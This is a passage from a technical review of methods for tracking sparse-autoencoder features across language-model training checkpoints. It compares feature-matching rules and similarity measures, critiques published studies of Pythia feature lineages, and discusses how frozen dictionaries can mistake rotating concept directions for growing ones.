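
Research on full training runs now mostly uses other methods, such as the shared code of Ge and colleagues and the independent dictionaries of Stecher and colleagues. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) track features through an image model's training in two ways. They apply a frozen dictionary to the other checkpoints, search independently trained dictionaries for the best match, and keep the higher of the two similarity scores. A feature can count as present if it kept its old direction or if it matches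 a feature in an independently trained dictionary.

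## Training separate dictionaries and matching their features

A dictionary inherited from an earlier checkpoint may keep an entry for a concept after the model has stopped using it. Training a new dictionary from random weights at every checkpoint avoids this, because each dictionary depends only on the activations of its own checkpoint. Researchers then match features across checkpoints by measuring their similarity, and so find out whether a feature lasts instead of assuming that it does.

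The drawback of separate dictionaries is that any accident in fitting one can look like a change in the model. A separate dictionary also doesn't always describe its checkpoint better than a crosscoder does. *Learning to Read Out* also trained 32 separate dictionaries on the readout of Pythia-160M, one for each checkpoint. These dictionaries reconstructed their checkpoints, but with far more active features per token than the crosscoder needed.

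### Comparing checkpoints without following features

The simplest way to use separate dictionaries is to compare the kinds of features they contain, without matching individual features. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) did this for a Japanese–English model with 1.8 billion weights. They fitted a TopK dictionary of 32,768 features to the middle layer at each of six checkpoints between step 10 and step 988,240.

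They labelled a feature English or Japanese if at least 90% of the text that activated it most was in that language, and mixed otherwise. Most features were mixed at the start, the two single-language groups grew by the middle of training, and the mixed group grew again towards the end. They also sorted 100 features per checkpoint by hand. Features for single tokens became more common first, followed by features for synonyms and related meanings.

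Inaba and colleagues conclude that the model learns each language separately before it connects them. The examples support this, but the category "mixed" covers two very different kinds of feature. At step 100, a typical mixed feature was active on unrelated fragments in both languages, while one at the end was active on passages that define a term, in either language. The late rise shows that more features respond to both languages, but not whether Japanese features widened to include English or new features replaced them. Finding out requires matching the features of one checkpoint with those of the next.

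### From a similarity matrix to lineages

The matching takes five steps:

1. Run the same tokens through two neighbouring checkpoints and encode each set of activations with that checkpoint's own dictionary.
2. Compute the similarity of every old feature to every new one, which gives a matrix with a row for each old feature and a column for each new one.
3. Choose pairs so that no feature has more than one partner and the total similarity is as high as possible.
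4. Reject any pair whose similarity is below a threshold.
5. Do the same for the next two checkpoints, and join the accepted pairs into lineages.

A feature with no accepted match at the previous checkpoint counts as a *birth*, and one with no accepted match at the next checkpoint counts as a *death*.

The rule in step 3 can change the history. Here is an invented example with three features at each checkpoint:

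| Old feature | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Legal citations | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Korean text | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Matching each old feature to its nearest neighbour pairs both citation features with New 1 and leaves New 2 unmatched, so it looks as if two features merged and another was born. One-to-one assignment instead selects the complete pairing with the highest total. Pairing New 1 with "citations" gives 0.90 + 0.30 + 0.70 = 1.90, while pairing it with "legal citations" gives 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.70 = 2.35. The method therefore selects the second pairing, and because all three pairs pass a threshold of 0.5, there are no births or deaths. A greedy rule that always accepts the highest remaining number gives a third result. It accepts 0.90 and then 0.70, which leaves "legal citations" with New 2 at 0.30. That pair fails the threshold,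 so "legal citations" counts as a death and New 2 as a birth.

With thousands of features, nobody can try all the pairings, of which there are $n!$. The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the best one in a time that grows roughly with $n^3$. It works with costs, which here can be 0.90 minus each similarity. It subtracts the smallest cost in each row from that row, then does the same for each column:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0.10&0.80\\0.05&0.60&0.70\\0.80&0.70&0.20\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0&0.10&0.80\\0&0.55&0.65\\0.60&0.50&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0.80\\0&0.45&0.65\\0.60&0.40&0\end{pmatrix}$$

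Every complete pairing uses one number from each row and each column, so subtracting the same amount from a whole row or column lowers every total equally and can't change which is lowest. None of the numbers is negative, so a complete pairing that uses only zeros has the lowest possible total. "Legal citations" has its only zero under New 1, which leaves New 2 for "citations" and New 3 for "Korean text". When the zeros don't allow a complete pairing, the algorithm keeps adding to and subtracting from whole rows and columns until they do.

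Applying the threshold only after the assignment can lose good matches. Suppose that feature A has similarities of 0.60 and 0.45 to new features X and Y, and feature B has similarities of 0.45 and 0.20 to them. The assignment pairs A with Y and B with X, because their total of 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 is higher than the 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80 from the other pairing. The threshold then rejects both pairs, so we record two deaths and two births even though A and X were similar enough to match. Setting every similarity below the threshold to zero before the assignment would prevent this.

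Nearest-neighbour and Hungarian matching, the two main rules, often agree in practice. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.978 between the sets of features they pair up, and prefers nearest-neighbour matching because it takes much less computation. Paulo and Belrose find that when a feature has a closer neighbour than its assigned partner, that neighbour is assigned to another feature. Both works compare dictionaries fitted to the same or similar activations. The two rules probably disagree more often between distant checkpoints, where one feature may have turned into several.

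*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares whole dictionaries using a softer alternative, *optimal transport*. Each feature's weight is its share of the dictionary's total squared activation. The method distributes this weight over the other dictionary's features to minimize total dissimilarity, with a small penalty that spreads the weight out. An old feature could send 60% of its weight to one new feature and 40% to another. But all the weight must be assigned, so even a new feature with no real predecessor receives some. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore also measure how much of a feature's weight goes to sufficiently similar features, which serves the same purpose as an acceptance threshold.

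### Direction or firing pattern

None of this fixes what similarity means. The two main measures are the cosine between decoder directions and the correlation between firing patterns on the same tokens:

$$s(u,v) = d_u \cdot d_v, \qquad r(u,v) = \frac{\sum_j (z_{j,u} - \bar{z}_u)(z_{j,v} - \bar{z}_v)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (z_{j,u} - \bar{z}_u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (z_{j,v} - \bar{z}_v)^2}}.$$

Here $u$ is a feature at the earlier checkpoint, $v$ is a feature at the later checkpoint, and $z_{j,u}$ is the activation of $u$ on token $j$. The decoder directions have length one.

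Suvorikova and colleagues prove that either measure can be 1 while the other is 0, even if both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly (they use a version of $r$ that doesn't subtract the means). For example, if Korean text always moves the activation equally along two perpendicular axes, a feature for one axis and a feature for the other are active on the same tokens but have perpendicular directions. Conversely, two features can share a direction while one is active only on Korean news and the other only on Korean fiction.

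The best argument for matching features by firing patterns is that a concept can move to a new direction and stay active on the same text, which is also the argument behind crosscoders. But directions can be computed without any text, and they are just as precise for rare features, whereas a firing pattern over a handful of tokens is mostly chance. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that codes can vary between two fits of a dictionary even when the directions look fairly stable.

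A correlation of 0.5 is also a fairly loose standard. Two features that are each active on 200 of 20,000 tokens, always at the same strength, reach it if they share just over half of those tokens. A third feature could share just over half its tokens with the second and almost none with the first. As with slowly turning directions, a lineage can meet the standard at every step and still end with a feature that is active on entirely different text from the first.

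One way to be stricter is to demand agreement. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* matches encoder and decoder directions separately, and counts a feature as shared only if both matchings pick the same partner and both similarities pass a threshold. Another is to compare what the features do. For two dictionaries of one model, Suvorikova and colleagues consider the change in the output when a feature's contribution disappears. If the rest of the model acts like a fixed linear map $J$, the similarity of the two effects is

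$$s_{\text{effect}}(u,v) = \rho(u,v)\,\cos(J d_u,\, J d_v),$$

where $\rho$ is their version of firing similarity. Two perpendicular directions can thus have the same effect if $J$ sends them to the same place. Between checkpoints, $J$ changes as well, so a feature whose direction has turned may still do the same job. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which tests matched features in an image model, suggests reporting how many pairs pass such an output test beside how many have a high cosine.

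### When directions match and features do not

Yang's *Feature Lottery?* shows that decoder directions can match closely even when one of the dictionaries is untrained. Yang trained a dictionary of 2,048 features on one layer of Pythia-160M and saved it about 55 times over 20,000 steps. The language model stayed the same, so only the dictionary could change. Hungarian matching of decoder directions between consecutive saves gave cosines of 0.984 to 1.000 throughout training, starting from the random initialization. Matching the random initialization directly to the finished dictionary gave 0.895.

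Judged by direction, each entry was the same feature throughout the run, but the firing patterns changed. Their match with the finished dictionary stayed at 0.13, the level expected by chance, for about 200 steps, then rose to 0.92 by step 1,212 and eventually to 1.0.

Crowding can't explain the high cosines, though Yang gives it as part of the explanation. Having more directions than dimensions doesn't give each direction a close partner by chance, because the closest of 2,048 random directions in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.13. A match of 0.895 means that the directions stayed near their random starting points while the encoder learned which tokens to respond to. The warning therefore applies above all to dictionaries with a common starting point, such as inherited ones or those fitted from the same random seed. A high cosine between dictionaries with unrelated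 starting points is good evidence that the features match.

Matching by firing pattern also has a flaw. It pairs features that are active on similar tokens, so anything computed from those tokens seems to persist. Yang measured how strongly each feature favoured one part of speech, and checked whether features that scored high early also scored high at the end. At step 46, when the dictionary entries had no identity yet, the correlation was 0.03 when following entries by number and about 0.30 after Hungarian matching on firing patterns.

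### Life histories in two Pythia models

Stecher and colleagues did the fullest study of feature lineages, using Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They trained 56 dictionaries, one for each of four layers at every checkpoint. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to match features between neighbouring checkpoints by their firing correlations over 20,000 tokens, and accepted pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5.

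A feature counted as alive only if it was active on at least 0.5% of the tokens, or 100 tokens. The average entry in these dictionaries is active on about 13. At the end of training, 2,408 features across the four layers of Pythia-160M met the threshold, or 1.2% of all entries. The life histories therefore describe unusually broad features and leave out nearly all of the specific ones. A feature can also be counted as newly born when its firing rate rises from 0.4% to 0.6%.

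Stecher and colleagues report that births per training step fell about 40-fold after the first 1,000 steps and about another tenfold over the rest of training. The spacing of the checkpoints accounts for part of this. The first interval is 1,000 steps long, the second 9,000, and the last four between 23,000 and 40,000. If poor matching produced the same number of false births at every transition, the rate of false births per step would be nine times lower in the second interval than in the first, and up to 40 times lower in the last four.

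But the counts themselves also fall. The paper weights births by the number of tokens on which the new features are active. For Pythia-160M, the weighted total is 1,288,000 at the first transition, 154,000 at the second and an average of about 23,000 over the last four. The early burst is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

### The persistent features

The paper focuses mainly on lineages present in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0, 51 in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. At step 1,000, when the smaller model still predicted text badly, 37 of the 51 and 29 of the 49 already existed. Over a third of the 51 were weakly active even in the untrained network.

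The paper also points out that stricter definitions make the group look older. Requiring features to appear at all six checkpoints leaves 37 in the smaller model. All of them are present at step 1,000 by definition, because that is the first checkpoint.

Another figure doesn't fit the count of 37. The paper reports that in Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter of features at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. With 3,198 features alive at step 1,000, about 340 would have survived from the broadest quarter alone. Further conditions may have narrowed the group. A table caption mentions two, that the features contain the firing patterns of many others and that their decoder directions sharpen steadily.

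The second condition matters for the paper's best-known claim, that features' firing patterns settle before their directions. Matching features by firing pattern already favours that result, and if features were included only when their directions sharpened steadily, the selection itself produced part of it. A fairer test would repeat the analysis with features matched by direction and see whether the order reverses.

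Stecher and colleagues also replaced the persistent features' final decoder directions with those from step 1,000. The loss rose by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, slightly more than when the features were removed. They conclude that most of the features' importance comes from the later adjustment of direction. However, using a wrong direction does more damage than removing the feature. If a feature should add a vector of length $z$, leaving it out causes a squared error of $z^2$, while adding a perpendicular vector of the same length causes an error of $2z^2$. The result therefore shows that the old directions no longer work, but it doesn't show how much of the features' importance arose late.

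### Removing the persistent features

To see whether the persistent features matter more than others, the team removed whole groups of features at once from all four layers. They measured how much the prediction loss rose compared with a baseline that already used the dictionaries' reconstructions in place of the activations. The loss is in nats, so a rise of 0.90 means the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.5 on average. One comparison group consisted of broad features that were at a similar place in the hierarchy but lasted for fewer than four checkpoints. Another consisted of features that contain no others.

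| Features removed | Pythia-160M (95% interval) | Pythia-410M (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | +0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | +0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad, not persistent | +0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | +0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Containing no others | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | +0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

For Pythia-160M, the intervals of the persistent and non-persistent groups overlap widely. Overlap alone doesn't rule out a difference, especially as both tests used the same 32 stretches of text. An interval for the gap of 0.33 nats would settle whether the groups differ, but the paper doesn't give one. The claim that persistent features have 91 times the effect of features containing no others means little, because the smaller effect is indistinguishable from zero.

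The results for Pythia-410M favour persistence much more clearly. Removing features that contain no others also did more harm than removing the broad, short-lived ones, which contradicts the idea that importance follows the hierarchy.

The appendix divides the smaller model's 51 features by how well a language model could label them. Nineteen had low-confidence labels or looked like artefacts, such as characters that mark an encoding error, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, and pieces of HTML. Removing these 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats, with an interval from 0.06 to 2.55. Removing the 32 readable features, which respond to patterns such as word endings and sentence openings, raised it by 0.001 nats, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.17.

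Stecher and colleagues' own numbers show no measurable effect without the 19, although they argue that the result still holds. The readable features may still matter in combination with the others, but there is no evidence that they support the model's predictions on their own. The very wide interval for the 19 suggests that a few stretches of text, perhaps full of odd characters, account for much of the effect.

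### Predicting which features will last

The team also trained a simple classifier to predict, from firing patterns at step 1,000, which features would turn out to be persistent. Its AUC was 0.80 for Pythia-160M and 0.83 for Pythia-410M. An AUC of 0.80 means the classifier ranks a randomly chosen future persistent feature above a randomly chosen other feature 80% of the time.

The classifier is much less useful for finding persistent features, because they are so rare. In the smaller model, 37 of the 3,198 candidates were persistent. Of the 37 candidates the classifier ranked highest, 4 were persistent, which is 9.3 times better than chance but still mostly wrong. The top 370 contained only about 17 of the persistent features.

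How broadly a feature fires was among the strongest predictors. Broad features may last longer, as Stecher and colleagues believe, or they may just be easier to follow. A feature active on 5% of tokens can lose half of them and stay well above the 0.5% limit, while one active on 0.6% falls below the limit after a small drop and is no longer recorded.

### A mass death at layer 11

None of Pythia-160M's persistent features come from its last layer, layer 11. The number of live features in that layer fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, so a list of lineages shows most of them disappearing. The model's prediction loss kept improving over the same period.

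Measured without any dictionary, the largest activation values shrank to about a seventh of their earlier size, and by the end of training the activations had contracted from the equivalent of 84 dimensions to 13. Replacing the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction harmed the model's predictions more than replacing them with their average. The feature deaths reflect a real change in the activations, but they are not evidence that the model lost about 570 concepts.

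### How well the dictionaries were trained

Each dictionary was trained for 4,000 steps on 256,000 tokens (the appendix gives 128,000), which gives only about 170 activations per entry in Pythia-160M. Inaba and colleagues used about 130 million tokens for a smaller dictionary. The shorter training makes a dictionary more likely to miss a feature that the model has at some checkpoint, which would cut the feature's lineage short.

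The appendix mentions a control with more training but gives figures only for layer 11 of Pythia-160M. Training on ten times as many tokens left 38 living features in that layer instead of 37, so short training didn't cause the collapse there. But layer 11 contributes no persistent features, so the control can't show whether the other layers' lineages would survive better training.

For the other control, the team repeated the analysis from independent random starts, three more for Pythia-160M and two for Pythia-410M. The number of persistent features varied by at most 12%, and at least 70% of them arose early in every run. The gap between persistent and non-persistent features recurred each time in Pythia-410M, but the team doesn't claim this in the appendix for Pythia-160M, where the evidence was already weaker. All these comparisons are of totals, so two runs could each produce about 50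 persistent features and share none of them.

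## What a frozen dictionary misses: rotated directions, new features and early checkpoints

A line plotted in a fixed basis shows only how much activity falls along one frozen direction. That amount can change because a concept grows stronger, but also because the concept's direction rotates, an unrelated concept drifts onto the frozen direction, or the model learns something for which the dictionary has no entry. So a concept may not have grown stronger when its line rises, or stayed the same when its line is flat.

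### How a turning concept looks like a growing one

Suppose that at checkpoint $t$ the model represents a concept with strength $s_t$ along a direction $c_t$ of length one, and that the frozen feature has direction $d$, also of length one. If the encoder reads along $d$ and nothing else is active, the feature's activation is

$$z(t) = d \cdot (s_t\, c_t) = s_t \cos\theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ is the angle between the two directions. The trajectory is a product of strength and alignment, and a plot of it can't separate them.

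In this table, the strength stays at 1 while the concept's direction turns toward the frozen one. The last column gives the share of the concept's squared length that the thresholded feature fails to reconstruct.

| Checkpoint | Angle | True strength | Activation | With a threshold of 0.5 | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75° | 1 | 0.26 | 0 | 100% |
| Second | 45° | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 50% |
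| Third | 10° | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 3% |

With the threshold, the feature appears to emerge at the second checkpoint and then strengthen, though only the direction changed. The line can also stay flat when a concept's strength changes. If the strength halves from 2 to 1 while the angle falls from 60 degrees to 0, the activation stays at 1.

In a real dictionary, another entry may lie close to the concept's old direction, especially if the training data came from several checkpoints. The plot then shows one feature fading while another grows, as if the model had replaced one concept with another. But the fading feature was active on the same tokens as the growing one, which suggests that both represent the same concept.

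### How far concepts turn

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, measured this turning in BERT models, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words. They trained new linear probes at every checkpoint for nine tasks, such as recognising parts of speech, and compared the directions that successive probes used. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when the probes' scores rose fastest, the directions turned by about 45 degrees from one checkpoint to the next. By the end of training, they turned by 5 to 20 degrees between checkpoints. The part-of-speech score had reached more than 90% of its final value by about step 10,000, but the directions those probes used kept turning after that.

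In a space with hundreds of dimensions, each of these turns is likely to go in a new direction, in which case their cosines multiply. Three turns of 45 degrees leave a cosine of 0.35, and a concept of strength 1 would fall below the threshold in the table. Twenty turns of 10 degrees still leave a cosine of 0.74. A frozen direction should therefore keep matching its concept much better late in training than early.

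Some of the measured turning may be noise, because two estimates of the same direction never agree exactly. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), which follows concept directions from layer to layer rather than through training, handles this by splitting the examples in half and estimating the direction separately from each half. Suppose the two estimates have a cosine of 0.8 at each checkpoint, and half-sample estimates from different checkpoints have a cosine of 0.7. If the errors are independent, the true cosine between checkpoints is about 0.7/0.8, or 0.875, which means the concept has turned by about 29 degrees rather than the 46 degrees implied by the uncorrected cosine.

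Refitted probes can also show whether a concept existed before its frozen feature became active. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained probes for 12 linguistic properties at each of 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. To remove what a probe can achieve by memorising words, they subtracted the score of a second probe trained on random labels, which were the same for every occurrence of a word. The difference between the two scores is called *selectivity*.

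In a separate test on Pythia-410M, a probe predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. Its selectivity rose fastest around step 300, while the model's own choice of verb form improved fastest around step 1,400. This suggests that the model already represented some grammatical information by about step 1,000. The nearly perpendicular directions that Ge and colleagues found before then could mean that the features did not exist yet, but a dictionary fitted to the last checkpoint could also miss information that the model already represented.

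### When the number persists and the meaning does not

The mirror problem is *false persistence*, in which unrelated activity falls on the frozen direction at an early checkpoint. The full activation of the feature, before any threshold, is

$$z(t) = s_t\cos\theta_t + \sum_k s_{k,t}\,(d \cdot c_{k,t}),$$

where the sum covers everything else the model represents on that token. Each term may be small, but together they matter. If activations have 768 dimensions with a typical size of 1 in each, their length is about 28, and a vector of that length pointing in a random direction has a component of about 1 along $d$. That is as large as the whole concept in the table above.

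A dictionary's thresholds filter out much of this interference. If the random components follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 0.5 standard deviations lets through 31% of tokens, and a threshold of 3 lets through only 0.13%. TopK dictionaries filter out less because they activate a fixed number of features on every token, even when none of them fits well.

Reading a feature's top-activating tokens at every checkpoint is a direct test for false persistence. Here is an invented example for a feature whose label, written at the last checkpoint, is "legal citations":

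| Step | Mean activation | Tokens with the highest activations |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.30 | "The", "He" and "In" at the start of sentences |
| 5,000 | 0.28 | "v.", "Section" and "Smith" in legal text, "The" elsewhere |
| 143,000 | 0.31 | "v.", "§" and "Section" in legal text |

The mean hardly changes. The first row shows that the early activity came from capitalised words, but anyone who read only the last row would conclude that the model had represented legal citations since step 500. Du and colleagues give each feature one label for the whole run, so their labels don't test whether what it responds to changes. A stricter test would have people label each checkpoint's list without knowing which checkpoint it came from. It would also show them passages with moderate activations, because a feature may keep its strongest examples while the rest change.

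Features can be active on the same tokens without representing the same concept. Even an untrained network gives each word its own random vector, so a feature may be active on "v." at step 0 simply because the word always has the same vector. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that probes on untrained models scored above 60% on parts of speech and on coreference (which words refer to the same thing), probably by memorising these vectors. In Wang and colleagues' test of verb number, a classifier that saw only the last word before the verb was right 84.7% of the time. Always guessing the more common answer was right 66.9% of the time, and the probe after step 1,000 was right about 93% of the time. To test whether a feature represents legal citations and not just the word "v.", researchers should therefore check whether it distinguishes "v." in court cases from "v." in football fixtures.

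Reading tokens doesn't help with the first checkpoint in the rotation example, because the frozen feature isn't active on any. Researchers can instead take the tokens on which the feature is active at the last checkpoint and train a new probe, with a random-label control, to identify them from the early activations. If the probe succeeds, the early checkpoint already represented the feature, but in a different direction from the frozen one.

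### Concepts that the dictionary has no entry for

A dictionary fitted to the first checkpoint has no entry for a concept that the model learns later. The concept's activity goes partly into the reconstruction error and partly into the existing features closest to it. If the nearest feature has a cosine of 0.4 with a new concept of strength 1, that feature's activation rises by 0.4, and the new concept looks like an old one growing stronger. Nghiem and colleagues fitted their comparison dictionary to the original model alone so that, like their trait directions, it used no information from fine-tuning. A study that relies on such a dictionary cannot conclude that fine-tuning only strengthens existing features, because the dictionary could hardly show anything else.

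A dictionary fitted to the final checkpoint can represent new concepts that persist, but it may have no entry for concepts that the model learned and then lost.

Pooling activations from all checkpoints narrows both gaps but does not close them. If 13 checkpoints contribute equally, a concept that exists only in the last one and is active on 1% of that checkpoint's tokens appears in about one pooled token in 1,300. An entry for a concept that no other entry covers reduces the total squared error in proportion to the concept's frequency times its squared strength. The late concept would therefore have to be $\sqrt{13}$, or about 3.6, times as strong as a concept active on 1% of tokens throughout the run to be learned as easily.

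How easily the pooled dictionary learns a new concept depends heavily on when the concept forms. Most of the amplification that Du and colleagues found happened before step 50, their second checkpoint. A concept that formed by then and lasted would be present in 12 of the 13 checkpoints, so the dictionary should learn it fairly easily. Its feature would be inactive at step 0 and steadily active afterwards, but a concept that already existed and only changed direction could look the same.

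Du and colleagues say their method is good at detecting new features, and they criticise SAE-Track, Xu and colleagues' method of inherited dictionaries, as poorly suited to this. In their abstract, they also announce a synthetic benchmark, with features known in advance, to test whether reinforcement learning can create new ones. But they report no results from it in the main text or appendix, so their claim to detect new features remains untested. A simple first test would be to add a known vector to the last checkpoint's activations on chosen tokens, refit the pooled dictionary, and record how common and how strong the vector must be before it gets an entry.

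The range of checkpoints used to fit a pooled dictionary affects which features it learns, even when the concepts are not new. *Learning to Read Out* fitted the Pythia-1B dictionary without the checkpoints before step 256, which removed nearly all of the early-decaying features. These had made up 24% of the total. When the paper instead kept the original dictionary and cut its trajectories off at step 256, the share was still 25.4%. The share therefore depended on which checkpoints were used for fitting, not on how much of each trajectory was examined.

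### Three dictionaries for the same weights

The same paper compares three ways of fitting a dictionary to the readout of Pythia-160M, the matrix with one row of weights for each token. It fits one dictionary to the last checkpoint only, 32 separate dictionaries to one checkpoint each, and a crosscoder to all 32 checkpoints together. The figures below are for dictionaries with 8,192 features.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Active features per row | Share of features active | Early checkpoints |
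|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint only | 0.793 at the last checkpoint | 1,088 | 13.3% | Fails |
| Separate for each checkpoint | 0.729 to 0.824 | 925 to 1,150 | 11.3% to 14.0% | Fits |
| Crosscoder | 0.776 over all checkpoints | about 204 | 2.5% | Fits |

The paper graphs the last-checkpoint dictionary's failure on early checkpoints but doesn't state a number. The crosscoder's explained variance stayed within 0.1 of the separate dictionaries' at every checkpoint, with roughly a fifth as many active features. A wider crosscoder, with 24,576 features, explained 0.920 of the variance with about 287 active. The crosscoder is sparse but large, because it needs an encoder and decoder for each checkpoint. At 8,192 features it has 403 million parameters, as many as the 32 separate dictionaries combined.

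The fits also used different settings. The team trained the last-checkpoint dictionary with a sparsity weight of 0.05 and the other two kinds with 0.3, which helps explain why so many of the last-checkpoint dictionary's features are active. They trained the crosscoder for 300 passes through the data and the others for 100. These settings probably don't explain why a last-checkpoint dictionary fits early weights badly, but they make the exact differences in sparsity less meaningful.

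The comparison also used readout weights rather than activations. The readout has one row for each token at each checkpoint, whereas a token's activation changes from sentence to sentence. The comparison supports the general worry that a late basis describes early training badly, but its figures may not carry over to activations. The sparsity advantage probably doesn't, because Ge and colleagues' crosscoder for activations had about as many active features as a dictionary trained on a single checkpoint.

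### How a dictionary goes out of date

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, calculate the cost of using an old dictionary for a simplified case, a linear autoencoder that keeps only the $k$ directions with the most variance. Let $P_0$ project activations onto the best $k$ directions at the start and $P_t$ onto the best $k$ at checkpoint $t$, where the activations have covariance $\Sigma_t$. The extra squared error from keeping the old directions is

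$$S(t) = \mathrm{tr}\big[(P_t - P_0)\,\Sigma_t\big] \;\ge\; \gamma_t\, \|\sin\Theta_t\|_F^2 .$$

Here $\Theta_t$ contains the angles between the old and new sets of directions, and $\gamma_t$ is the gap between the $k$-th and the next largest variance. Suppose there are two dimensions with variances of 4 and 1, and we keep one direction. If the main direction turns by $\theta$, the extra error is $3\sin^2\theta$. Small turns therefore add very little error, with 0.09 at 10 degrees compared with 1.5 at 45 and 2.8 at 75.

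They then tested real dictionaries on five generations of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, each trained only on text written by the generation before it. Control versions had the same amount of training on human text. In every generation, the frozen dictionaries reconstructed the self-trained Pythia models' activations worse than the control's, and the widest dictionary's reconstructions worsened most. In Gemma, the layer 5 dictionary still worked well, but reconstructions got moderately worse at layer 12 and much worse at layer 19.

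This was an unusually damaging kind of training. By the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 2.13 times the control's. The comparison also subtracts whatever the frozen dictionary loses under ordinary training, which is the loss that matters most for tracking features. Each sequence of models comes from a single training run. Still, the results show that one layer's dictionary can go badly out of date while another's still works, so researchers need to check the dictionary at each layer they study.

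Most of these problems arguably arise in long training runs. Fine-tuning usually changes a model much less, and in Du and colleagues' run, the dictionary fitted the last checkpoint almost as well as the first. That is a good reason to prefer a frozen dictionary for short fine-tuning, where its stable directions are most useful and least likely to mislead. This reasoning applies better to familiar concepts than to new ones, because fine-tuning can leave almost all activations unchanged and still add one rare behaviour, such as a response to a secret trigger. Du and colleagues also found the largest changes in the last layers, where Gupte and colleagues' frozen dictionary did worst.

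### Checks for a fixed-basis trajectory

The first thing to report is unexplained variance at every checkpoint. If it rises steeply toward either end of training, the dictionary no longer describes the model there, and changes in its features are hard to interpret. Flat unexplained variance is weaker evidence that the dictionary still fits, because averaging over all tokens hides rare concepts. Suppose that activations have 1,536 dimensions with a variance of 1 in each, and that a concept of strength 5 is active on 1% of tokens. Missing it completely adds only 0.00016 to the overall score, but about 0.016 on the tokens where it is active. In Du and colleagues' run, the overall score rose by 0.018, which is enough to hide the loss of more than a hundred such concepts. Calculating the score separately on each feature's own tokens would make the test much more sensitive.

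Even a perfect reconstruction score wouldn't rule out rotation. If a concept moves from one direction to another and the dictionary covers both, reconstruction stays equally good while a different feature becomes active. Gupte and colleagues make the related point that updating a dictionary can recover the right space of directions without concentrating each concept in the same few features. When they trained the old Pythia dictionary further on each new model, reconstruction largely recovered, but probes limited to the best few features still did worse than in the control. A dictionary can also score well without well-learned directions. The one in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* explained 80% of the variance while most of its directions were still close to their random starting points, compared with 86% at the end of its training.

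The direction of the reconstruction error is informative, as well as its size. For a known feature, researchers can take the tokens on which it is active at the last checkpoint and average the error on them at each earlier checkpoint, after subtracting the average error over all tokens. In the rotation example, this average has length 1 at the first checkpoint and 0.71 at the second, because the dictionary is missing a consistent vector on those tokens. If the concept had been absent at the first checkpoint, the average there would have been near zero. To search for unknown concepts, researchers can fit a small second dictionary to the errors and look for directions that grow during training. Only growth points to something new, because errors already present at the first checkpoint reflect the dictionary's ordinary shortcomings.

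A second frozen dictionary, trained at the other end of the run, separates turning from growth most clearly. Suppose that the concept in the first example turns within one plane, and that the first-checkpoint dictionary has an entry exactly along its original direction. Before any threshold, the activations are:

| What happens | Dictionary | First checkpoint | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
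| The concept turns | Last checkpoint | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| | First checkpoint | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| The concept grows in place | Last checkpoint | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| | First checkpoint | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.98 |

The last-checkpoint dictionary gives the same curve whether a concept turns into its final direction or grows along a fixed one. In the first-checkpoint dictionary, the concept's feature fades in the first case and rises in the second. A wholly new concept would have no matching entry in the first-checkpoint dictionary, and that dictionary's reconstruction error would grow on the relevant tokens. To compare the two dictionaries, researchers have to match their entries, preferably by the tokens on which they are active, since the directions may differ. A missing match doesn't prove that the concept is new, because the first dictionary may have failed to learn a concept that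 the model already had.

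## What counts as a stable feature when dictionaries are retrained

Features can fail to match between checkpoints even if the model has not changed. Researchers can measure how often this happens by training two dictionaries on the same checkpoint with different random seeds, which set the dictionaries' starting weights. Because the model is the same for both, every mismatch comes from the dictionaries.

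### How often two dictionaries agree

Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. They used Hungarian matching to pair features across dictionaries, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

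By this rule, two dictionaries with 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, and two with 32,768 features for Pythia-160M shared 42%. The share fell with larger dictionaries or more active features per token, and rose with longer training. Comparing more dictionaries, each trained from a different seed, matched more features, but the gain was slow. With nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

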